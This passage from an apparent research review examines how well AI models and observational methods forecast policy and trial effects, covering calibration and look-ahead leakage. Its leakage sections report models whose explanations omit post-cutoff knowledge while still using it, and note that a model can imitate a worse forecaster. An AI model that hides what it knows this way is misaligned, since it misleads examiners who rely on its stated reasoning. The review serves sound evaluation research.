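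The intervals from Chetty and colleagues have been tested less than those from Bernard and colleagues. Chetty and colleagues prove that their intervals should have at least the stated coverage on average if biases follow a bell curve and there are enough trials, but they do not report how many of the 37 trial results fell inside. The estimated bias of $1,717 is also uncertain, with a standard error of $730.

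Raj Chetty has a stake in the method's success because he leads Opportunity Capital, an organisation that builds on it to invest in training programmes, as the paper discloses. Keeping the control groups out of the models guards against tuning the models to match them. But the team chose which trials and which years of earnings to use, and evaluators had published many of the trials' results years earlier. A test on new trials, with the estimates published before the results, would be more convincing.

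### Which cases the measured bias applies to

To use the $1,717 for a programme without a trial, an analyst must assume that the bias in its estimate comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials. The way people come to enrol must be similar, including the role of traits like motivation that tax records do not show, but the programme's effect can be completely different. Chetty and colleagues therefore limit the method to career training for working-age adults with past earnings, and exclude programmes that select their applicants carefully.

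Their own results show that the assumption can fail even within that field. When they leave out the trials of welfare-to-work programmes and subsidised jobs, the estimated bias in the rest falls to zero. They take this to mean that $1,717 is a cautious figure for ordinary training programmes. It also implies that the typical bias in the excluded trials was larger than $1,717, so an analyst who applied the pooled figure to a new welfare-to-work scheme would give intervals that are too narrow.

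Using only the most similar trials may leave too few to measure the bias. Bernard and colleagues considered dividing their 44 trials into more similar subsets and found that it would increase the expected uncertainty. They preferred to treat the bias in each study as equally informative about the bias in a new one. This is defensible when an analyst knows nothing that would predict the bias, but an analyst assessing a welfare-to-work scheme can learn something about its likely bias from the results of Chetty and colleagues.

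The same arithmetic can test any forecaster, including an AI model that predicts trial results. An examiner collects the forecasts before the results are known, measures the gaps between forecasts and results, subtracts the trials' sampling variance from the average squared gap, and compares the remainder with the uncertainty the forecaster stated. If an AI model's forecasts typically missed by $900 and the trials' sampling error was $700, the model's own typical error would be √(900² − 700²), or about $566. An 80% interval of ±$256 would then be far too narrow.

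For an unenacted policy, the forecasters in such a test must also work without any participants' outcomes. Chetty and colleagues know what participants earned after training and have to predict only what they would have earned without it. Nobody has used the universal voucher, so its forecaster has to predict earnings both with and without it. The $1,717 measures only errors in predicting earnings without the programme.

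## How well do AI models predict the results of randomised trials?

Forecasting a trial's result is much the same task as forecasting the effect of a policy that was never enacted, except that the trial forecast can eventually be scored against the actual result.

Economists have collected many such forecasts from people. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for collecting predictions of research findings. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a fairly good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

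Averaging people's forecasts removes the errors that differ from person to person but not the ones they share. If a thousand people each overestimate every effect by half, their average will also be too high by half, although it may rank the programmes correctly. AI forecasts also often rank effects well but exaggerate their size.

### Simulating the participants

Researchers can get a forecast from a language model by having it stand in for the trial's participants. They describe a person to the model, add the message that person would see in the trial, and ask how the person would answer. They collect many answers with and without the message, and the forecast effect is the average answer with it minus the average answer without it.

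In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. In the final version of the study, from 2026, which covers 469 effects, the correlations were still high, but the forecasts systematically overestimated the size of effects. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though about as high as those of pooled experts.

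A high correlation between forecast and actual effects does not show that the forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose five messages raise support for a law by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points. A model forecasts 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 points, each with an 80% interval of 3 points either way. The correlation is 1, but only the first interval contains the actual effect. An official who could afford only one message would pick the best one using these forecasts. But if the official were willing to pay for any message that gains at least 5 points, they would buy four, and only one would gain that much.

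The official could correct these forecasts by dividing them by three, but would need results from similar trials to know that three was the right number. A model may also exaggerate some kinds of effect more than others. When researchers used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments, it recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*. An interaction is a difference in the effect between groups or conditions, which a minister needs to know when deciding whom a programme should target.

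### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers who have no trial to compare with often check whether simulated people answer like real ones. This is a poor test of whether a model forecasts the effect accurately. Suppose average support for a law is 60 out of 100 without a message and 62 with it. One model simulates averages of 61 and 68, so its answers are nearly right, but it forecasts an effect of 7 points instead of 2. Another simulates 45 and 47. Both averages are 15 points too low, so it still forecasts the correct effect of 2 points.

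Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how well AI models predicted individual answers and average effects in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They used three small, older models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models were off by 24 to 26 points on individual answers, close to the 23 to 24 points for two simple regressions. But on the average effects, the models were off by about 9 points, while the regressions were off by about 4.

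When Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar real people, all three models matched individuals' answers more closely, but their errors in predicting the effects grew in eight of nine cases. Claude's error for the effects on people's actions rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that told the models to reason from a psychological theory about values and beliefs reduced the errors in eight of nine cases. Choosing between the two prompts by how closely the answers matched individuals' answers would usually have led a researcher to the one with larger errors in the predicted effects.

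Effects on actions were the hardest to predict. The correlation between climate beliefs and action was only 0.11 in the human data but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, which suggests that the model partly inferred what people would do from what they believed. This is a serious weakness for a government, because most policies aim to change behaviour.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, looked at behaviour directly, using two trials in Sweden and rural Ghana that encouraged Covid-19 vaccination and checked official records of who got vaccinated. They asked GPT-4o and four open-weight models for each participant's probability of getting vaccinated. Without data from the trial itself, the models missed vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In the part of the Swedish trial that Batistoni and colleagues set aside for testing,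 a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points. After training on other vaccination studies, the four open-weight models put the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. (The training data included few cash incentives, and a labelling error made one of those look harmful.)

Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a fifth of the participants from the same trial, as a ministry might do after a small pilot. The predicted vaccination rates became realistic, and the typical error across the five Swedish effects fell to between 1.3 and 3.3 points. The trained models still did not reliably beat a forecast that nothing would have any effect, which had a typical error of 2.3 points.

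It's hard to conclude more because the trials measure effects imprecisely. A forecaster who knew the true Swedish effects could still appear to miss by as much as 3.5 points. In Ghana, where whole villages received the same treatment, the figure is 14.3 points. So we can't tell from either trial whether a model had learned the effects or had learned nothing. But a forecast of 45 points for the Swedish payment misses by more than this imprecision can explain.

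### Asking for the effect itself

The simpler method is to describe the trial to a model and ask what effect the researchers will find. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) did this for one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the earlier GPT-3.5. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports another study, in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of about 300 published field experiments with roughly 78% accuracy, but did worse on those about gender and those outside the West. Some of those results may have been in GPT-4's training data.

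The best evidence on newer models comes from Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, which uses the plans that economists file publicly before a trial. Vivalt found 39 papers that had suitable plans and had first released results in 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the plans without seeing the papers, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Most of the questions dropped out before scoring:

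| Condition | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote the question from a plan | 14,103 |
| The paper reports a matching result | 5,307 |
| The result converts into standard deviations of the outcome | 3,171 |
| The result is a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| The match between question and result is close enough | 1,519 |
| The question is not about how an effect varies with a continuous characteristic | 1,459 |

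The remaining questions come from 36 papers. The reviewers who judged the matches did not see the forecasts, so they could not favour questions that the models had answered well. But about nine in ten questions are missing, many because the paper did not report a matching result. The missing questions may have been harder or easier to predict than those that remain.

Vivalt took several precautions against leakage, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data or search results. The models had no web access, and each forecast only results that came out after its training data ended, which for Astra meant papers from May 2026 onwards. Vivalt excluded a whole paper if any of its findings had appeared earlier, even in a seminar abstract or a press interview. The models also had to report any result they remembered, and they reported remembering results from some of the excluded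 papers but from none of the 39. Finally, Vivalt removed up to about half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best, and the models still beat a simple benchmark on the rest.

Errors in this study are in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, across 862 questions from 21 papers. The next table gives its mean squared error, along with those of two simple forecasts. The last column covers the 19 papers with usable standard errors, and subtracts the trials' sampling noise in the same way as the tests of observational estimates did:

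| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Taking square roots gives a typical error of 0.12 SD in Astra's predictions of the true effects, which were typically about 0.20 SD. That improves on knowing nothing, but the typical error is still more than half the size of the typical effect.

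Vivalt also compares the models with a more demanding alternative, a statistical average of earlier studies of the same intervention. In a collection of older development trials, predicting each paper from the others gave a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But the effects in that collection were larger, which made larger errors possible. After Vivalt rescaled them to match the newer papers, the error fell to 0.035, and the remaining gap with Astra was not statistically significant. There were no human forecasts of the 2026 trials, so the study cannot show whether Astra would have beaten a panel of economists.

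The newer models exaggerated much less than GPT-4 did when it simulated participants. Vivalt fitted a line relating results to forecasts, which would have a slope of 1 if average results rose as much as forecasts did. For the papers since May, the slope was 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Astra. A slope of 0.86 means that results were 0.086 SD higher on average for each additional 0.10 SD in the forecast.

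But these slopes depend heavily on two papers. Every question has equal weight in the fitted line, and 594 of the 862 questions come from a study of newspaper subscriptions during Brazil's 2022 election and a study of racial discrimination by American nursing homes. The plans for both included pilot findings. The nursing-home plan, for example, gave racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points for three kinds of response. Astra's accuracy does not depend on such hints, since its mean squared error rose only from 0.021 to 0.023 when Vivalt left out every paper with pilot findings. But that calculation weights papers equally, so it shows little about whether the slopes would change.

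### What the 80% intervals contain

Vivalt asked each model for a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, they contained 65.3%, and it is the only model for which Vivalt can rule out calibration. Wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors, so their width gave some indication of which results were hard to predict.

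This test is less precise than the number of questions suggests. Coverage here is an average over papers, so each of the four papers with a single question counts as much as the Brazilian study with 319. If hits and misses within a paper have a correlation of 0.5, Astra's 862 questions carry about as much information on coverage as 33 independent ones. Distinguishing 80% coverage from 70% would take about 140 independent questions. Astra could therefore be moderately overconfident without this test detecting it.

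A second problem is that the intervals are for the result that a paper reports, which includes the trial's sampling error. Vivalt's prompt asked the models to allow for it. A minister wants to know the true effect, and good coverage of reported results does not guarantee good coverage of true effects. On the questions with standard errors, Astra's typical error was 0.154 SD, made up of about 0.120 SD of error about the true effects and 0.095 SD of sampling noise in the trials. (The squares add up.) Compare two models that both make errors of this size but explain them differently:

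| | Model that judges both correctly | Model that blames the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty about the true effect | 0.120 SD | 0.060 SD |
| Expected sampling error | 0.095 SD | 0.140 SD |
| 80% interval for the reported result | ± 0.20 SD | ± 0.20 SD |
| 80% interval for the true effect | ± 0.15 SD | ± 0.08 SD |
| Share of true effects inside that interval | 80% | 48% |

If errors follow a bell curve, both models' intervals contain about 80% of reported results, so a test like Vivalt's could not distinguish them. But when a minister asks about the true effect of a national scheme, the second model's intervals will miss that effect more than half the time. Using the intervals for reported results instead would not solve the problem. They would contain about 90% of true effects, so they are wider than 80% intervals should be, and their width depends on the size of a trial that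 nobody is running.

An examiner could distinguish between the two models by asking for and recording an interval for the true effect. Once the trial's results are published, the examiner would widen the interval to allow for the trial's standard error and check whether the result falls inside. Vivalt has standard errors for 538 of the questions since May, so this test could be run on the same papers with new forecasts. The test would also show whether the models' wider intervals identify programmes whose effects are uncertain or merely trials with few participants.

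The models also had unusually good information. Vivalt chose trials with detailed plans, and among these, trials with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. A plan typically names the participants, the treatment and the exact outcome, but a proposal in an election manifesto may specify none of these. Vivalt suggests that researchers could get better forecasts by describing their studies more fully, though well-documented studies may instead be easier to predict for other reasons.

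Nearly all of the 39 studies are trials of particular treatments, such as an AI tutor, a savings scheme or a message about corruption. Only two lack random assignment. They examine school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits, and they come closest to what a legislature decides. Two studies are too few to show whether AI models forecast the effects of such rules as accurately as they forecast the results of trials.

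### Spending, jobs and the rules of a platform

Two other studies test AI models on responses to real policies, without a trial to measure the effect. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) uses six American surveys to set 32 prediction tasks. In some, the model predicts how a household's spending or employment changed after an event such as a tax rebate or a job loss. In others, it predicts how a household would respond to a hypothetical change. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, reduced the error on numerical answers by 12.2% compared with assuming no change. Decision trees trained separately on each task reduced it by 19%, but they need data on how households responded to the policy in question, which nobody has for a policy that was never enacted.

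On the tasks about policies and shocks, Fable's improvement over the assumption of no change was 13.6%. This isn't evidence that it could predict the policies' effects. Household spending varies for many reasons, and it often falls after an unusually expensive month. A model that couldn't predict a rebate's effect could still beat the assumption of no change by predicting those falls.

When the models did predict a response, they often overestimated its size. One survey asked households how much of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate. The median answer was 5% of the extra money, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. The question is hypothetical, so households might spend more than they say. But Huang and colleagues find that overestimation was generally largest on the policy tasks.

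They also found the opposite kind of error, which matters when simulating participants one at a time. In one task, half of a group of unemployed people were still unemployed a month later, but three leading models predicted that 94% to 100% of them would be. Suppose a programme raises the chance of finding work within a month from 40% to 45%. A model that gives the more likely outcome for each person will predict that nobody finds work, with or without the programme, and so will forecast no effect. Asking the model for each person's probability of finding work avoids this problem.

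Huang and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on ordinary household predictions, then tested it on policy tasks it had not seen. The training reduced its error on numerical policy tasks by 10%, and they conclude that the gains carry over to new policies. But even when they averaged 16 answers to each question, the trained model's error was 13% higher than that of a forecast that households would not respond.

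*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines platform-wide rule changes on the Chinese social network Weibo, which lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. Between 2023 and 2025, Weibo changed or updated the rules of this system five times, for instance by paying for approved corrections. Fan and colleagues asked whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same over two periods after each change, 40 questions in all. Astra got 66.7% right, while three other AI models scored between 39% and 53%. Twelve people who knew the system averaged 50.0%. Answering "rise" every time would have scored 40%.

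To set the correct answers, Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to activity before each rule change, used it to forecast activity afterwards, and counted a rise if actual activity was more than 20% above the forecast. The results therefore include the effects of anything else that happened on Weibo at the time, and they warn against reading the answers as causal. With only five rule changes, much of Astra's lead could also be luck. All five changes took place before April 2026, when Astra's training data end.

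### Why the results differ

The models' age explains some of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 could not predict the experiment on which GPT-4 matched the experts. On Vivalt's 21 most recent papers, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, compared with Astra's 0.021. The worst results above come from small or older models, so Astra would not necessarily forecast a 45-point effect for the Swedish payment. But newer models still make such mistakes. Astra and Fable 5.1 were among the models that predicted households would spend 30% to 40% of a raise.

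The method probably matters as well. When a model forecasts an effect directly, its forecast can reflect general patterns in trials, including that most effects are small. In a simulation, the model answers separately for each imagined participant, and nothing pulls the difference between the groups towards a plausible size. None of these studies tried both methods with the same model on the same trials, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the method.

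Another reason is that the effects in these studies differ in size. For a yes-or-no outcome that about half of people choose, Astra's median error of 0.053 SD is 2.7 percentage points. A forecast with that error is good if a programme changes behaviour by 10 points. In the Swedish vaccination trial, it would have been no better than forecasting no effect, which was typically off by only 2.3 points.

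The training voucher is an even harder case. If yearly earnings among eligible adults have a standard deviation of $40,000, an error of 0.053 SD is about $2,100, five times the forecast gain of $400. Astra's errors on earnings may be smaller than its errors on other outcomes, because few programmes change earnings by a large fraction of a standard deviation. But a gain of $400 is only 0.01 SD. Without adjusting for past earnings, a trial would need more than 300,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so trials of ordinary size cannot show whether a model can distinguish such a voucher from one that has no effect.

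## Does a test on past policies measure foresight or memory?

Vivalt's test of recent models uses only 36 papers because the results had to be newer than the models' training data. Economists have evaluated thousands of older programmes, enough to measure coverage separately for training schemes, tax credits and school grants, but those evaluations are in the training data. A model that correctly "forecasts" what PROGRESA did for school enrolment in Mexico may just be repeating a published result. Economists call this error *look-ahead bias* when the leaked answers come from after the supposed date of the forecast.

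### Instructions to forget

The easiest fix to try is telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tried this with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They told it to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters up to its training cutoff. For quarters after that cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. They add that even if the instruction had lowered the model's score, this would not have shown that the model had ignored what it knew, because a model that knows the answer can imitate a worse forecaster.

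Newer models have the same problem. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. Each possible answer appeared twice, once labelled as already known and once as a prediction. Adding an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" cut the share of answers labelled as known from 39% to 1%, but accuracy hardly changed. Discarding the answers labelled as known doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5 was right in 75% of the answers it labelled as predictions for the period its knowledge covered, compared with 33% for later dates, which is close to guessing.

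An examiner cannot rely on reading the model's reasoning either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only information from before 2023. The models did much better on questions they could have seen answered in training than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that gap. The gap was largest for models trained to reason at length, even though 98.8% of their explanations mentioned nothing from after the cutoff.

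Later questions might just be harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, had a worse score of 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions whose answers neither model could have seen in training.

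All of this evidence concerns economic statistics and news events. A programme's effect usually appears in a few papers, so models may remember it less well than the unemployment rate. The instruction to forget removed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder for models to suppress. If so, famous programmes like PROGRESA are the least suitable for testing a model, even though they have the best evaluations.

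### How the answers get in

Training text is the most obvious route. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe three others.

A model may know about events after its stated cutoff. Developers may keep training it on users' feedback, or put recent news in its standing instructions. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This could have been a guess, since by October newspapers were already discussing a visit. A model's knowledge can also end before its stated cutoff. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, with a stated cutoff of December 2023, did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021.

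Search results can also leak later information to a forecaster. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 questions about past events. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the chosen date, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. Some pages had been updated without a new date, and others had links to recent stories beside the old text. When an AI forecaster used pages with strong leaks, its Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.10. Even a perfect date filter would not correct the ranking of results, which reflects what people now consider important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

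Better filters reduce leaks, but even a low leak rate can affect many questions. *OracleProto* (2026) audited filtered search results and found that 1.37% still contained a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks are independent and a forecaster reads 20 results per question, about 24% of questions will have at least one leak.

Finally, the examiner's choice of questions can give away answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a forecaster in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the examiner already knows the answer in 2025, it must be "no". A test of policy forecasts could have a similar flaw if the examiner picks programmes that are well known because they worked. A model that forecasts a large benefit for every programme would then do well, even if it had never seen the evaluations.

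### Tests for leakage

In the Bank of Russia working paper *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) describe a way to check whether a model follows an instruction to forget. In one prompt, they tell the model that today is May 15, 2005, give it the latest US figures for the interest rate, growth and inflation, and forbid it to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. They then ask for the interest rate a year later. In another prompt, they keep the figures and the cutoff but change today's date to February 15, 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should follow the same distribution.

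Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test with figures from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed. The forecasts differed most around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. With figures from November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the true date than under the fake one, mainly because they treated the correctly dated figures as signs of a recession. DeepSeek's explanations often seemed logical and cited no forbidden events, but when given identical figures dated 2030, it gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

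This failure doesn't prove that the models used the outcome. A real forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about the crisis, so the models may have used only that background knowledge, which the test prohibited. They also failed a second version that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, but background knowledge could explain that result too. Qwen3 clearly used hindsight at least once, when it justified an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by citing the collapse in oil prices later that year.

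Another common check compares a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model legitimately has more relevant background knowledge about the months just after its cutoff than about later months. Background knowledge should fade gradually, so Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff. Alternatively, they recommend comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. When they applied these methods to real models, they found one clear sign of leakage, and none in five models that the simple check would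 have flagged.

It also helps to compare against a model that can't know the answers, because such models don't always score at chance. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether American growth had been above 2% that quarter. Some models trained only on earlier text ranked a strong quarter above a weak one up to 64% of the time, apparently by associating certain dates and eras with growth. Six of seven modern models did better than the main comparison model, which suggests real memory. But Arunkumar and colleagues detected no benefit from that memory when the modern models used Federal Reserve documents to help estimate current growth. Their test could reliably detect only an improvement of about 9% or more, so a smaller one is possible.

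### How memory hides overconfidence

Leakage is especially harmful in a test of calibration, because an interval centred on a remembered answer always contains it. Suppose a model recalls the results of 25 out of 100 past trials exactly. On the other 75, its 80% intervals are too narrow and contain only 73% of the results, or about 55. In total, 80 of the 100 intervals contain the result, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If r is the share of answers that the model recalls and c is its coverage on the rest, then:

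apparent coverage = r + (1 − r) × c

The next table shows what an apparent coverage of 80% can conceal. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

| Share of answers recalled | True coverage on the rest | Intervals too narrow by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 5% |
| 25% | 73% | 13% |
| 50% | 60% | 34% |

A larger test doesn't reduce the distortion, because the same share of its answers will be remembered. Nobody can remember the effect of a policy that was never enacted, so a minister who asks about one will get forecasts with the coverage shown in the middle column.

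Leakage can also lead an examiner to make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model's 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time when it doesn't already know the answer. If it recalls a quarter of the answers on a test, its measured coverage will be 85%. An examiner who concludes that the model is too cautious and narrows its intervals until measured coverage falls to 80% will reduce its coverage on untried policies to about 73%.

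A vague memory of a policy's outcome inflates a model's apparent accuracy almost as much as an exact one. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a programme a 40% chance of raising earnings, and the programme did raise them. Its Brier penalty would be 0.36. If the model has absorbed some favourable press coverage that moves its forecast halfway to certainty, the forecast rises to 70% and the penalty falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie show that moving a fraction w of the way to the truth always removes w(2 − w) of the penalty, so even w = 0.3 removes about half.

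For economic statistics, a recall rate of 25% would be low. GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that Qian and colleagues used to measure knowledge, where guessing would score about 27%. If it guessed whenever it couldn't recall a value, it recalled about two-thirds of them. None of these studies measured the recall rate for programme evaluations, so an examiner can't simply correct for recall.

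### Disguises and frozen archives

An examiner could remove names and dates from a description so that the model doesn't recognise the case. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on transcripts of companies' earnings calls. After they removed names, places, dates and numbers, GPT-4o still identified one call as the furniture maker Ethan Allen's from the first quarter of 2018. It recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Well-known programmes would be just as hard to disguise. Most models would recognise a school subsidy that a government assigned by lot to 320 of 506 villages. The examiner could leave out the lottery, the villages and the subsidy's conditions, but a forecaster needs some of those details to predict the effect.

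A *frozen archive* fixes the search problem by saving web pages when someone writes the question. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes one that FutureSearch built for 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,100 pages for each. The archive lets researchers rerun a forecast under identical conditions, which live searches don't allow. But it can't remove what a model learned in training. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because it leaked answers. Such an archive therefore stops being useful for new models within months, though it remains a fair test for older ones.

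### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also train a new model only on text from before a chosen year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced a series of such models, the earliest trained on no text from after 1999. Researchers could in principle test that model on two decades of later reforms.

The main drawback of these models is that they are less capable. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters. At that size, their models averaged 58% on seven tests of common sense and reasoning, compared with 69% for an ordinary Google model of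 the same size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, models from both series scored about 23%, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably due more to their small size than to their cutoffs, since ordinary models as small as DatedGPT did little better. Kelly and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use such models to simulate responses to reforms, but they tested theirs on language tasks and stock returns.

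Clean text is scarcer for earlier periods. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. But Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that talkie can name the American president of 1936. To keep modern information out of their own model, trained on text up to 1913, they had to remove modern library stamps and catalogue notes from scanned books. They also avoided the usual method of teaching a model to follow instructions, because it uses answers by living people or modern AI models, which bring in modern ideas. Talkie also knows much less than a modern model. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

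Testing even a capable model trained only on old text would measure only that model's calibration. An official who consults GPT-6 Astra needs to know whether Astra's intervals are too narrow, and nobody can remove the past 20 years from Astra. Models trained on old text are more useful as comparisons to help estimate how much a modern model remembers, which is how Arunkumar and colleagues use them. Zhang and Stadie warn that this method will overstate the leakage if the comparison model is too weak to benefit from recent background knowledge.

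### Waiting for new results

Apart from simulated worlds, whose histories nobody has published, the cleanest test uses results that did not exist when the developer finished the model. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only results from after the model's release date, or at least from a few months after its stated cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies this test to economic statistics by collecting forecasts before each official publication.

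This works well for monthly inflation but is slow for policies. The trials that Chetty and colleagues used measured earnings two to five years after people enrolled, by which time the developer may have retired the model that made the forecast. An examiner can shorten the wait by choosing trials that have finished but not yet reported, as Vivalt in effect did. But if each year supplies about 39 suitable papers, the number Vivalt found, collecting the roughly 140 independent cases needed to test coverage will take more than three years. The training data of a model released after that could include all of the results, so its examiner would have to start again.

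## What can be checked when no real outcome will ever arrive?

Researchers have looked for other ways to check forecasts about policies that were never enacted. Some build artificial worlds where they can see what happens with and without a change. Others check whether a forecaster's answers obey the rules of probability, or whether separate forecasters agree.

### Rerunning history in a simulation

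Intelligence analysts who review a failure often conclude that things would have gone better if somebody had acted differently. Hardly anyone had measured how accurate such conclusions are, according to *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme summary from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme measured this by having hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but the summary gives no accuracy figures.

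*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, one of the programme's research groups, describes teams of three people who each learned one of five simulated games, then spent 12 hours over six days working out what would have happened in three altered versions of it. Each team answered 18 questions. The researchers tried ten ways of improving on a simple average of the members' forecasts. The best, which included each person's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones, improved the score by only 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the game's actual outcome made the score worse by 0.0019. Differences this small could easily be luck, but they don't support the idea that people who are good at predicting what happens are also good at judging what would have happened.

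### ForecastBench-Sim

Lee and colleagues' ForecastBench-Sim tests AI models using a simulation, the game Freeciv, in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. It stops each game at turn 60 and converts the saved position into a report of about 300 lines, listing every civilisation's cities, treasury, technologies and recent history. A model reads the report and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. For example, it might give the probability that the Komi, who have 19 cities, will have more than 25 at turn 240, or give five percentiles for the number they will have.

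To test forecasts of an intervention, the researchers change one thing in a copy of the saved game, tell the model about the change, and score its forecast against what happens in the copy. Because they make the change themselves, the question is causal and not merely conditional.

Even the ordinary questions were hard for the models. Across 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 games, the average Brier scores of nine selected models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The models averaged 0.205 for turn 90 but 0.287 for turn 210, which is worse than always answering 50%. They made almost no mistakes on questions about the current turn, so they had understood the reports. In a pilot with ten human participants, the average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

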